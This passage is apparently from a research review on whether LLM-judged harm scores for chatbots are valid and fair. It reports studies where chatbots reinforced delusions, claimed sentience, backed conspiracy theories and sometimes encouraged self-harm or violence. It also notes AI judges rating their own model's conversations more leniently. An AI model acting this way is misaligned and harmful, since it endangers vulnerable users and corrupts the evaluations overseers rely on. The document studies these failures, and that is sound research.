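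Some of the largest values of τ came from severe mistranslations in the test, and native speakers traced others to cultural differences. Refusals were weakest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 versions of Grok.

This analysis can't separate an unsafe chatbot from a harsh judge, because a judge that marked down every Bengali reply would raise γ for Bengali. When Zhang and colleagues compared their AI judge with two human raters, agreement (kappa) was 0.80 to 0.83 overall but averaged 0.96 in English. The judge may be less accurate in other languages, or the human ratings may be less accurate, since the raters relied on Google Translate for six of the ten languages.

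Other studies suggest that verdicts do shift with language. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that switching the language flipped 10% to 14% of a judge's verdicts, despite an instruction not to favour any language. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that repeating an identical request changed 7% to 14% of verdicts. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study by Fu and Liu in which judges scored the same content in different languages, and agreement was low, with an average kappa of about 0.3. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), that study covered 25 languages, and agreement was worse in those with little training data, even for judges with multilingual training.

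Scores are probably more comparable on some axes than on others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly stable agreement across languages on whether a chatbot refused a violent request, but weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. Judging whether a chatbot encourages dependence seems closer to judging cultural sensitivity, because norms of warmth differ between cultures.

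Loadings, as well as intercepts, can differ between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on hateful messages and similar-looking harmless ones. Two of the authors work for the company Tuteliq. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than native speakers at telling the two kinds of message apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

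A score near chance has a loading near zero, and adjusting the intercept can't fix that. Such a score can even look fair if a report covers only false alarms. For example, a system that flags almost nothing in Arabic will seldom flag a harmless Arabic message, so Arabic speakers will seem well treated.

*EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, tries to reduce such misses by listing in its rubric the indirect expressions for a crisis used in each locale. This is sensible, but it gives the judge different instructions in each language, which makes an invariance test more necessary.

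### Users who speak different dialects

A well-known failure of invariance in harm scoring involves dialect. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues studied widely used collections of social media posts that people had labelled for offensive language. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, the labels correlated with features of African American English, and classifiers trained on them were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

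Part of the bias was therefore in the human labels. A classifier that matched them perfectly would also have reproduced the bias, and its developer could have cited the agreement as evidence of validity. In later work, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A developer who validates a harm judge against a small group of clinicians could have the same problem.

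Newer systems also have this problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) studied reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training. On average, these models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English.

Törnberg (2026) tested invariance more directly in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. He wrote 20 short messages in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English, keeping the content the same, and asked 19 language models yes-or-no questions about them. Eighteen of the models called the vernacular versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to call them angry, by an average of 15 points.

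Since the content was the same, real differences in what was being scored can't explain the gaps. But Törnberg created the vernacular versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so the gaps could be larger or smaller for real messages.

Harm judges usually score only the chatbot's words, which may partly protect the scores from bias against the user's dialect. But judges also read the user's messages, so if a dialect makes the user sound angrier, a calm reply may look dismissive. A chatbot that picks up the user's dialect may also get worse scores. A developer could test whether the user's dialect affects how replies are scored by having native speakers rewrite only the user's messages in another dialect, then rescoring the same replies.

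### Users of different ages and with different diagnoses

When users differ in age or diagnosis, giving the same words different scores is a mistake if the score describes the chatbot's behaviour, but not if it describes risk. "Why not stay up and finish it tonight?" is harmless advice for most people but risky for someone entering a manic episode. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about a chat, which means something different coming from an unknown adult than from an older sibling planning a surprise.

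*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* reports that ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour were highest with simulated users with psychosis or mania, and lowest with those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Chatbots may really behave worse with the first two groups, or the users' alarming messages may lead the judge to rate the replies as more concerning.

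Comparing replies that SIM-VAIL's doctors rated as equally concerning may not show whether equal scores mean equal harm, because matching on a noisy rating can create a false gap between groups. If the rating has reliability R and the groups' true averages differ by d, a perfectly fair judge will still show a gap of (1 − R)d after matching. For example, if R is 0.41, the correlation between two of the doctors, and d is two points, the false gap is about 1.2 points.

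It would be safer to keep the chatbot's reply the same and change only what the conversation reveals about the user. ImpactBench has a teenage and an adult version of every scenario, but the chatbot writes a new reply for each, so a difference in scores can reflect how both the chatbot and the judge respond to the user's age. Rescoring one transcript with only the stated age changed would isolate the judge's effect.

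### Judges that score their own model

Comparisons between chatbots are unfair if the judge favours some of them. To test for this, Weilnhammer and colleagues gave the same 357 conversations to four judges that were also among SIM-VAIL's nine chatbots: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. On average, a judge rated its own model's conversations 0.9 points lower for concerning behaviour than the other three judges did. Each of the four models was both a chatbot and a judge, so differences in how harsh the judges are overall largely cancel out in this average.

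The result doesn't show whose scores were right, since the other judges could have been too harsh. The study's first author rated 30 conversations from each chatbot, and those ratings would allow a rough check. Either way, a 0.9-point difference is large on a scale from 1 to 10 and could easily change the order of two similar chatbots.

The researchers found no such leniency towards other models from the same developer. They compared Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as judges of Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots. Scores were only 0.06 points lower when the judge and chatbot shared a developer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference did vary significantly by developer, but with two judges and two developers, this could arise without favouritism if one judge were harsher than the other on every chatbot.

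Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the nine chatbots, and it also scored the individual exchanges. The scores it gave its own exchanges, which the study uses to trace how risk builds up, may therefore be too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their analyses never used a model to judge itself, but this is true only of the scores for whole conversations.

Another of their checks has a similar weakness. They retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, and its average rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which they note is still lower than the next-safest chatbot's 3.02. But the 3.02 came from the original test, which used Claude models as user and judge, so the comparison assumes that the two judges are equally harsh and the two simulated users equally provocative. GPT-5.2 also rescored all 810 conversations, and comparing the chatbots' averages on those scores would be fairer.

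### Judges that differ in severity

Judges can agree on which cases are worse and still disagree about how bad they are. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 audit of essay marking, had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese exam essays, each out of 1,000 points. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, so a school choosing a judge by correlation would have seen little sign of the difference in severity.

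On four sets of English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%. A range across 11 judges is naturally wider than the gap between two people, but the standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times larger.

A new version of a judge can score the same text differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was only 19 points. On a harm scale from 1 to 10, a shift of 13% of the scale would be about 1.2 points. A developer who updated the judge between two chatbot releases could easily mistake such a shift for a change in the chatbot.

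The audit also found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes it studied, though detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. Adjusting each version against 100 human-marked essays removed, on average, almost all of the false 133-point drop.

Individual decisions remained poor after adjustment. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before adjustment. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A fixed correction also can't help if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the essay. On two of the four English sets, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, and on another the pattern was reversed. A harm judge that pushed scores toward the middle, as on those two sets, would make severe conversations look milder and mild ones look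 worse.

The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity separately from the thing being rated:

log-odds of the next higher rating = level of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that rating

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used it to compare language models with people who had rated social media comments for hate speech. All nine main models called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. If harm judges follow the same pattern, scores could fall merely because developers keep upgrading their judges.

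The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Across nine models and 14 identity groups, the model was significantly stricter or more lenient than its overall severity predicted in 82 of 126 combinations. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. The analysis used nearly 6,000 comments, so some of the statistically significant differences may be small. Still, the results suggest that subtracting a single number from all of a judge's scores won't make them comparable for every group.

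### Prompts and rating scales

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) is more reassuring. It combined ten language models, three prompts and four rating scales into 120 judges, and compared their toxicity ratings of single sentences with people's. When converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average ratings differed from people's by a mean of only 0.16 points.

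But some choices mattered much more. Changing only the rating scale shifted average toxicity scores by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 tended to overestimate how toxic sentences were, perhaps because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Longer prompts that explained each rating reduced the problem. No model was consistently best, and one ranked first with four combinations of prompt and scale but ninth with two others.

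In the study, judges also marked answers to difficult questions as right or wrong. Accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3% for every design, but the kinds of mistakes differed. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52.4% for the longest. Similarly, two judges in a harm test could have the same accuracy even if one mostly misses harmful conversations and the other mostly raises false alarms.

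These small average errors may not carry over to harm scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that design mattered more for toxicity than for sentiment, on which people agree more. Whether a chatbot encouraged dependence over ten turns is probably at least as subjective as toxicity, so the essay results may be the better guide. The agreement of 0.96 between SIM-VAIL's reworded rubrics is encouraging. This version of the ICC counts constant differences as error, so the figure would have been lower if one wording had made the judge much harsher.

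### Which comparisons survive partial invariance

Often only some items work differently across groups. In 1989, Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén argued that researchers can still compare group averages if they let those items have a different intercept in each group. Suppose a dependence axis has four items, and the judge scores one of them a point too high in Spanish. The plain average for Spanish conversations will be 0.25 points too high, but an estimate anchored on the other three items will avoid this error.

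It is hard to tell which items are fair. The data would fit equally well if three items were a point too lenient in Spanish and Spanish speakers really did experience more harm. Analysts usually assume that most items are fair, or that the most similar ones are, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 40 anchor prompts. Bilingual clinicians could check that assumption on a small sample.

Many useful comparisons don't need equal intercepts. If the judge adds a point to every Spanish conversation, a developer can still rank chatbots on Spanish conversations, or measure how much a safety fix lowers the Spanish scores, because the extra point cancels out. With equal loadings, the developer can also test whether the fix helped Spanish speakers as much as English speakers. These comparisons require the same judge version, prompt and rating scale, and a judge that isn't one of the chatbots being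 compared.

Comparing the average harm in two languages requires equal item intercepts, or enough comparable items to correct for unequal intercepts. Applying a shared cut-off also requires equal measurement error. Bentley found that the VERA-MH judge agreed with clinicians more closely for some chatbots than for others. The same pass mark could therefore miss more of one chatbot's dangerous conversations than another's, even if the judge were equally strict with both.

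## Do the scores predict harm to real people?

A harm axis could pass every test described so far and still be unrelated to what happens to users. To check, researchers compare the score with a criterion, an outcome measured independently of the score, such as how often users see their friends three months later. Evidence that the two are related is called criterion validity. Four of the five scoring systems compared earlier can't provide this evidence on their own, because their users are invented and have no real outcomes to measure.

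### Kinds of criterion validity

Suppose a developer wants to validate a dependence score using a chatbot's real users. The developer could look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Concurrent validity:** the score relates to an outcome from about the same time, such as a questionnaire on dependence that users fill in that week.
- **Predictive validity:** the score relates to a later outcome, such as time spent with friends three months on.
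- **Known-groups validity:** the score differs between groups that already differ on the outcome, such as people in treatment for compulsive chatbot use and similar people who are not.
- **Incremental validity:** the score improves a prediction that the developer could already make from simpler information, such as minutes of use.

A measure is usually more strongly related to outcomes recorded at the same time than to later ones. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked 114 adults why they used AI, then surveyed them again a year later. They measured problematic use, which is use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. A model based on motivation, age, education and mental health explained 63.5% of the variance in problematic use when motivation was measured in the same survey, but 38.6% when it was measured a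 year earlier.

Both figures may be too high because the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. The one on motivation covers using AI to escape stress, and the one on problematic use covers turning to it to relieve anxiety. Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use only at the end. Some participants may already have had the problem when they first reported their motives, so the study can't show that motives predict who will develop it. The predictors were survey answers, and a score based on transcripts might predict problematic use better or worse.

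### Does each axis predict its own outcome?

If dependence and delusion reinforcement are separate harms, the dependence score should predict withdrawal from friends better than the delusion score does, and the delusion score should better predict firmer delusional beliefs. Each axis's score should also improve predictions made from the total score alone.

An axis can correlate with an outcome and still add almost nothing to a prediction based on the other axes. Suppose later withdrawal from friends correlates at 0.30 with the dependence score and at 0.20 with the delusion score, and the two scores correlate at 0.59. The dependence score alone explains 9.0% of the variance in withdrawal. Adding the delusion score raises this to only 9.1%, because nearly all of its correlation with withdrawal comes from its overlap with the dependence score.

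To test an axis against the total, an analyst could fit

later outcome = a + b × starting level + c × total + d × axis + error

The starting level matters because a judge might give high dependence scores to people who were already isolated. If d is zero, the axis should get no more weight than the others when predicting this outcome. In the example, which leaves out starting levels, the sum of the two scores explains 7.9% of the variance, and adding the dependence score separately raises this to 9.1%. A study would need nearly 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

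The most convincing evidence that two axes measure distinct harms is a crossover, in which the dependence score best predicts withdrawal and the delusion score best predicts firmer beliefs. A clear improvement in prediction isn't proof, because both axes could measure the same thing while the judge rates one more consistently. Giving the more consistent axis extra weight would then improve prediction, but that axis should be the better predictor of every outcome.

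Suh and colleagues measured four motives for using AI: escape, social contact, entertainment and practical help. Each motive predicted problematic use a year later when analysed separately, but none remained significant when all four were in the same model. The four significant correlations were therefore not evidence of four separate risks, though a study of 114 people is too small to show that the motives are all the same thing.

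### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The largest experiment on psychological outcomes discussed here is a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a version that used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

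The participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes. The last column below gives the regression coefficient for daily time with the chatbot, after adjusting for the first measurement of each outcome.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | Average at first measurement | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
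| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | PCUS | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | 0.04 |

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so these changes could be due to the season or anything else that happened that month. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, but Fang and colleagues did not assign usage time. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more, so some of the association may run in the other direction.

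At equal usage, people in both voice groups reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those in the text group, but these advantages faded with heavier use. Comparing people at equal usage undoes some of the randomisation, because the assigned version affected how long people talked. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day and those assigned text averaged 4.35, so adjusting for time removes any harm or benefit that came from talking longer.

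### What the transcripts added

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 31,857 conversations from the same trial, using 25 AI classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, problematic use, seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most of the classifiers describe emotional content rather than harm, but "potentially dependent" and "problematic use" resemble dimensions of a harm score.

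People who said they were lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more often, and people who socialised more triggered them less. The researchers found no clear pattern of this kind for emotional dependence or problematic use, although some of the classifiers are named after these outcomes. Both were first measured after a week, and both started near the bottom of their scales, which left little variation to detect.

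Differences between the trial's groups also hint that emotional content tracks loneliness better than dependence. Emotional signs were most common in the text group, which was lonelier and more dependent than the voice groups at equal usage. They were also more common in conversations on assigned personal topics, but people assigned those topics reported more loneliness and *less* dependence than people who chose their own. A count of emotional signs would have ranked the groups correctly for loneliness in both comparisons, but wrongly for dependence in the second. This evidence is limited because the differences are small and come from only a few groups.

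The heaviest users of the chatbot triggered the classifiers more often and reported more dependence. A classifier could therefore appear to predict harm when it only reflects time spent. Usage time correlated at −0.217 with the change in socialising, accounting for about 5% of the variance. A transcript score would need to predict better than usage time does, since a developer can measure time without reading anyone's conversations.

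Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues compared the classifiers with survey answers from around 400 heavy users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is concurrent evidence from outside the transcripts, but seeing a chatbot as a friend isn't necessarily harmful. Phang and colleagues leave open whether measures based on individual conversations can predict longer-term effects on users.

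### A year with an AI companion

Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves.

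None of these measures directly predicted well-being a year later, once the model accounted for starting well-being and current use. A weak indirect path linked early use to later use, which was associated with lower well-being. The direct and indirect paths combined had standardised effects of only about −0.05 to −0.06.

Relationships within the second survey were stronger. People who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact. But they measured all three at once, so it is also possible that people turned to chatbots after losing contact with friends.

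An earlier survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they disclosed a lot. Some participants also donated their chat histories, which a language model sorted by topic. Collecting donated histories and surveying the donors later would make a good predictive study, because researchers could score the conversations before anyone knew the outcomes.

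Dropouts could bias such a study. In Suh and colleagues' survey, 74% of the people who dropped out had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. If the people harmed by a chatbot are the least likely to answer a second survey, a valid score could appear not to predict harm.

### Outcomes inferred from the same transcript

An easier approach is to look for signs of harm in the conversation itself. This risks criterion contamination, where the information that produced the score also influences the measured outcome. For example, a judge might give a high delusion score because a user writes "you've opened my eyes", then count the same sentence as evidence that the user became deluded.

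The disempowerment study's classifiers for actualised disempowerment found reality distortion in 0.048% of its 1.5 million conversations and action distortion in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations. The summaries describe some users who cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and others who sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and later wrote that "it wasn't me".

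These disturbing accounts are some of the only evidence from real users that the axes relate to harm. But the same judge rated the potential for harm and checked for actual harm, and it checked only conversations it had already rated as having moderate or severe potential. The study therefore can't show how many harmful conversations the potential ratings missed.

Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound, since people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. Most users with actualised reality distortion still believed the distorted story, so they had no reason to complain. But false alarms could inflate the rates. The study analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential. If those were the ones checked for actual harm, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 130 of the 270 cases.

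*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) gives a clinical reason for looking beyond transcripts. Two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Someone can also deteriorate by losing sleep or withdrawing from others while the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

Morrin recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. For serious harm, clinicians could invite patients to donate transcripts and, with consent, link them to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of psychiatric case notes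 that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review had clinical information but not the patients' transcripts, and most harm scores are based on transcripts alone.

### Why user approval can't be the criterion

Developers already collect large numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies from users, but harmful conversations do not necessarily get worse ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had thumbs-up rates above the baseline for all three kinds of distortion.

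User approval is a poor measure of harm. A user who believes that Claude has exposed a conspiracy will probably be grateful, and most people rate a reply before they have seen its consequences. A developer who used approval to validate the harm score would conclude that higher scores meant less harm.

The finding doesn't validate the harm score either. Users may like replies that distort their judgement, or the judge may be flagging good advice that users are right to like. Sharma and colleagues add that people may simply want to defer to an AI. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same users weeks later whether they still endorsed what they had believed or done.

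### Conversations from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, some of whom they found through a support group. Journalists had corroborated some of the cases, and one participant had died by suicide. An AI judge labelled each message using 28 codes, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

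The judge found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots'. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases. (One passage gives 17%, which may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which it discouraged violence.)

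These conversations help with content validity because they show what a rubric needs to cover. They also allow comparisons within each person's history. For example, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. Length is a less contaminated outcome than a judge's opinion because a computer can count messages, but a long conversation isn't in itself a harm.

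The study can't show that any code predicts harm, because it has no unharmed users for comparison. In all but one of the 19 histories, the chatbot represented itself as sentient or as having feelings. Unharmed users might have seen the same thing in histories this long, which average about 20,600 messages. If a chatbot did something in only one of every 1,000 replies, a user who received 10,000 replies would almost certainly see it at least once.

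Moore and colleagues also excluded histories with no evidence of delusions, so using the remaining ones to estimate how often harmed users have delusional conversations would be circular. A known-groups study would need similarly heavy users of the same chatbots who were not harmed, and judges who didn't know which group each transcript came from. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe these participants and shouldn't be used to classify conversations as delusional.

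In August 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers turned conversations like these into a test called *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). It gives language models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported harm. Each model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The history for the following test keeps the chatbot's original reply instead of the new one, so all models face the same situations, with real rather than simulated users.

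All the models tested showed fewer delusional, sycophantic, relationship-building and harm-facilitating behaviours than the original transcripts. GPT-4o also did much better than the transcripts, even though it had produced most of them, so the difference does not establish that chatbots have become safer.

Selection explains much of this. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, and a researcher collects only those replies. If the same chatbot answers the same messages again and its errors are random, only 10% of the new replies will be harmful, so harm will appear to fall by 90% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A new model's score should therefore be compared with the score for GPT-4o's new replies, not its original ones. Moore and colleagues note that the replayed conversations may also have been milder because they lacked features such as memory and the original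 system prompts.

DelusionEval makes the test situations more realistic but doesn't provide a measure of real harm to check the scores against. No user read the new replies, so nobody knows whether a different answer would have helped. The researchers warn against taking a good result as evidence that a model is clinically safe. Because the 589 histories come from 18 people, a model could do well by handling a few people's recurring themes.

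### When harm is rare

Even a score with good criterion validity may be bad at identifying which users are at risk. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is truly harmful. A judge flags 85% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity), about as many as the best VERA-MH judge caught, and correctly leaves 99% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). For 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
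|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 999 | 1,084 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,901 | 98,916 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 85 of the 1,084 flagged conversations, or about 8%, are harmful. In a validation set where half the conversations were harmful, 99% of the same judge's flags would be correct. A developer who reports only the 99% figure will mislead a safety team. The prevalence in the example is realistic. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential, their most common severe distortion, in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, about 6% of flags would be correct.

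False flags also accumulate as a user has more conversations. If a person has 300 harmless conversations and each has a 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 95%. Phang and colleagues describe a similar bias in their classifiers, which flag a whole conversation if any message triggers them, so longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake.

Raising specificity to 99.9% would increase the share of correct flags in the example to about 46%. The share may be even higher for explicit statements. In the study of harmed users, the judge flagged 81 messages as suicidal out of a huge number, and the researchers confirmed 69 of them, or 85%. They had set a strict cut-off to limit false alarms, and they didn't report how many suicidal messages the judge missed. They confirmed only 62% of the flags for violent thoughts.

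Recognising that someone has written about suicide is also much easier than predicting whether that person will attempt it. Clinicians have struggled for decades to predict attempts using suicide risk scales.

A second check could remove many false alarms. If another judge had the same accuracy and made independent errors, 88% of the conversations flagged by both would be harmful. Two similar AI judges are unlikely to make independent errors, so a human reviewer would probably be more useful. Without a second check, only 8% of flagged conversations would be harmful. That may be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot mention a helpline, but not if it leads to a locked account or a call to the police.

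### Ranking chatbots

A score that is unreliable for individuals can still compare chatbots, because errors average out over many conversations. If chatbot A is harmful in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and chatbot B in 3 of every 1,000, a judge with the same accuracy as before would flag about 1,084 of 100,000 conversations with A and 1,252 of 100,000 with B. The difference of 168 is about 3.5 times its standard error, so the judge would almost certainly rank the chatbots correctly, even though most of its flags are wrong. With 1,000 conversations each, the ranking would be not much better than chance.

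The raw flags understate the difference, since B is three times as harmful but gets only 15% more flags. If the developer knows the judge's accuracy, this formula recovers the true rates:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this gives (0.01084 − 0.01) / 0.84, or 1 in 1,000.

The ranking depends on the judge being equally accurate for both chatbots. If A is warmer and the judge sometimes mistakes warmth for harm, the judge's false alarm rate for A might be 1.3% instead of 1%. A would then get about 1,384 flags, more than B, and would look worse even though it is safer. Collecting more conversations would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

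Averaging also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Fang and colleagues' classifiers labelled 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3.2% for text. A safety score based on this behaviour would rate text as safer. But at equal usage, people assigned the engaging voice reported less dependence and less problematic use than those assigned text. The classifier may have been counting ordinary interruptions, since Fang and colleagues suggest that voice users were sometimes cut off before finishing a thought.

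Three versions of one chatbot are too few to validate or reject a ranking. A better study would randomly assign volunteers to many chatbots, score each chatbot on separate conversations, and check whether the scores predict the volunteers' average outcomes.

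## What went wrong with composite scores that were used before validation?

Doctors, psychologists and AI researchers have relied on composite scores before checking what the totals measured or predicted. Suicide risk scales, technology-addiction questionnaires and the HELM Safety leaderboard went wrong in different ways, and a composite of harm axes could have all of the same problems.

### Suicide risk scales

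William Patterson and colleagues published the SAD PERSONS scale in 1983. It gives a patient one point for each of ten risk factors for suicide, such as being male, being depressed, having attempted suicide before and having no spouse. They recommended hospital admission for anyone who scored 7 or more. They had tested whether the scale helped medical students to judge risk as experienced psychiatrists would, but not whether it predicted what patients did later. Hospitals adopted it anyway, along with many similar scales. A survey of 32 English hospitals found more than 20 tools in use.

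*Predictive accuracy of risk scales following self-harm* (Quinlivan et al., 2017) compared several of these scales at five English hospitals. Clinicians completed the scales for 483 episodes in which someone had come to hospital after self-harm. The clinician and the patient also each rated, from 1 to 10, how likely a repeat was. According to hospital records, 145 of the episodes (30%) were followed by repeat self-harm within six months.

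In the table, positive predictive value is the share of flagged episodes that a repeat followed.

| Scale and cut-off | Episodes flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD PERSONS, 7 or more | 8 | 1% | 25% | 0.55 |
| SAD PERSONS, 5 or more | 58 | 16% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Modified SAD PERSONS, 6 or more | 112 | 28% | 36% | 0.58 |
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule, any item | 412 | 97% | 34% | 0.72 |
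| Clinician's single rating, 6 or more | 228 | 74% | 47% | 0.74 |
| Patient's single rating, 6 or more | 226 | 69% | 44% | 0.72 |

At the cut-off for hospital admission, SAD PERSONS flagged eight episodes, two of which were followed by repeat self-harm. It missed the other 143 repeats. Its flags were correct 25% of the time, while flagging patients at random would have been correct 30% of the time.

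A plain sum lets minor factors outweigh serious ones. On SAD PERSONS, a 60-year-old widower with a chronic illness and few friends scores 5 without any points for his mood, while a depressed, single woman of 30 who has attempted suicide before scores 3. The modified version gives extra points to some of the serious factors, but its AUC was only slightly higher than the original's.

The Manchester Self-Harm Rule has four items, including past self-harm and current psychiatric treatment, and any one of them puts the patient at moderate or high risk. The rule flagged nearly every episode that was followed by repeat self-harm, but only by flagging 85% of all episodes. About three-quarters of the patients had harmed themselves before, so the past self-harm item alone flagged most of them.

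No scale did clearly better than asking the clinician or the patient, and SAD PERSONS did significantly worse than either. Even the clinicians were wrong about more than half of the episodes they flagged, so Quinlivan and colleagues doubted that clinicians' ratings should guide care either.

The study is limited because many patients were too unwell to take part or refused, and because repeat self-harm is not the same outcome as suicide. Clinicians may also have given more help to patients who seemed to be at high risk, which would make a good scale look worse. Quinlivan and colleagues thought this effect was probably small, because suitable treatment was scarce and only modestly effective. In a larger set of about 4,000 episodes, SAD PERSONS had an AUC of 0.51, which is barely better than chance.

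In *Self-harm* (2022), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the health service in England, told clinicians not to use such scales to make predictions or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that clinicians should focus instead on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Some researchers have criticised the evidence review behind the guideline and want future updates to draw on better studies.

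One reason for the change was that a "low risk" label could be falsely reassuring. The University of Nottingham cites a national inquiry into suicides between 2009 and 2019. In 46% of cases, the person had been in contact with mental health services in the week before they died, and services had classed 80% of these people as low risk. That figure shows how dangerous it would be to treat a low score as a sign that someone is safe. It doesn't prove on its own that the labels were uninformative, because if services had classed 95% of all their patients as low risk, the other 5% would still have been nearly five times as likely to die by suicide as the rest.

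A developer could make the same mistake by exempting conversations with low composite scores from human review. Quinlivan and colleagues' comparison also suggests testing whether a harm composite's total predicts outcomes better than one overall rating, such as SIM-VAIL's rating of concerning behaviour.

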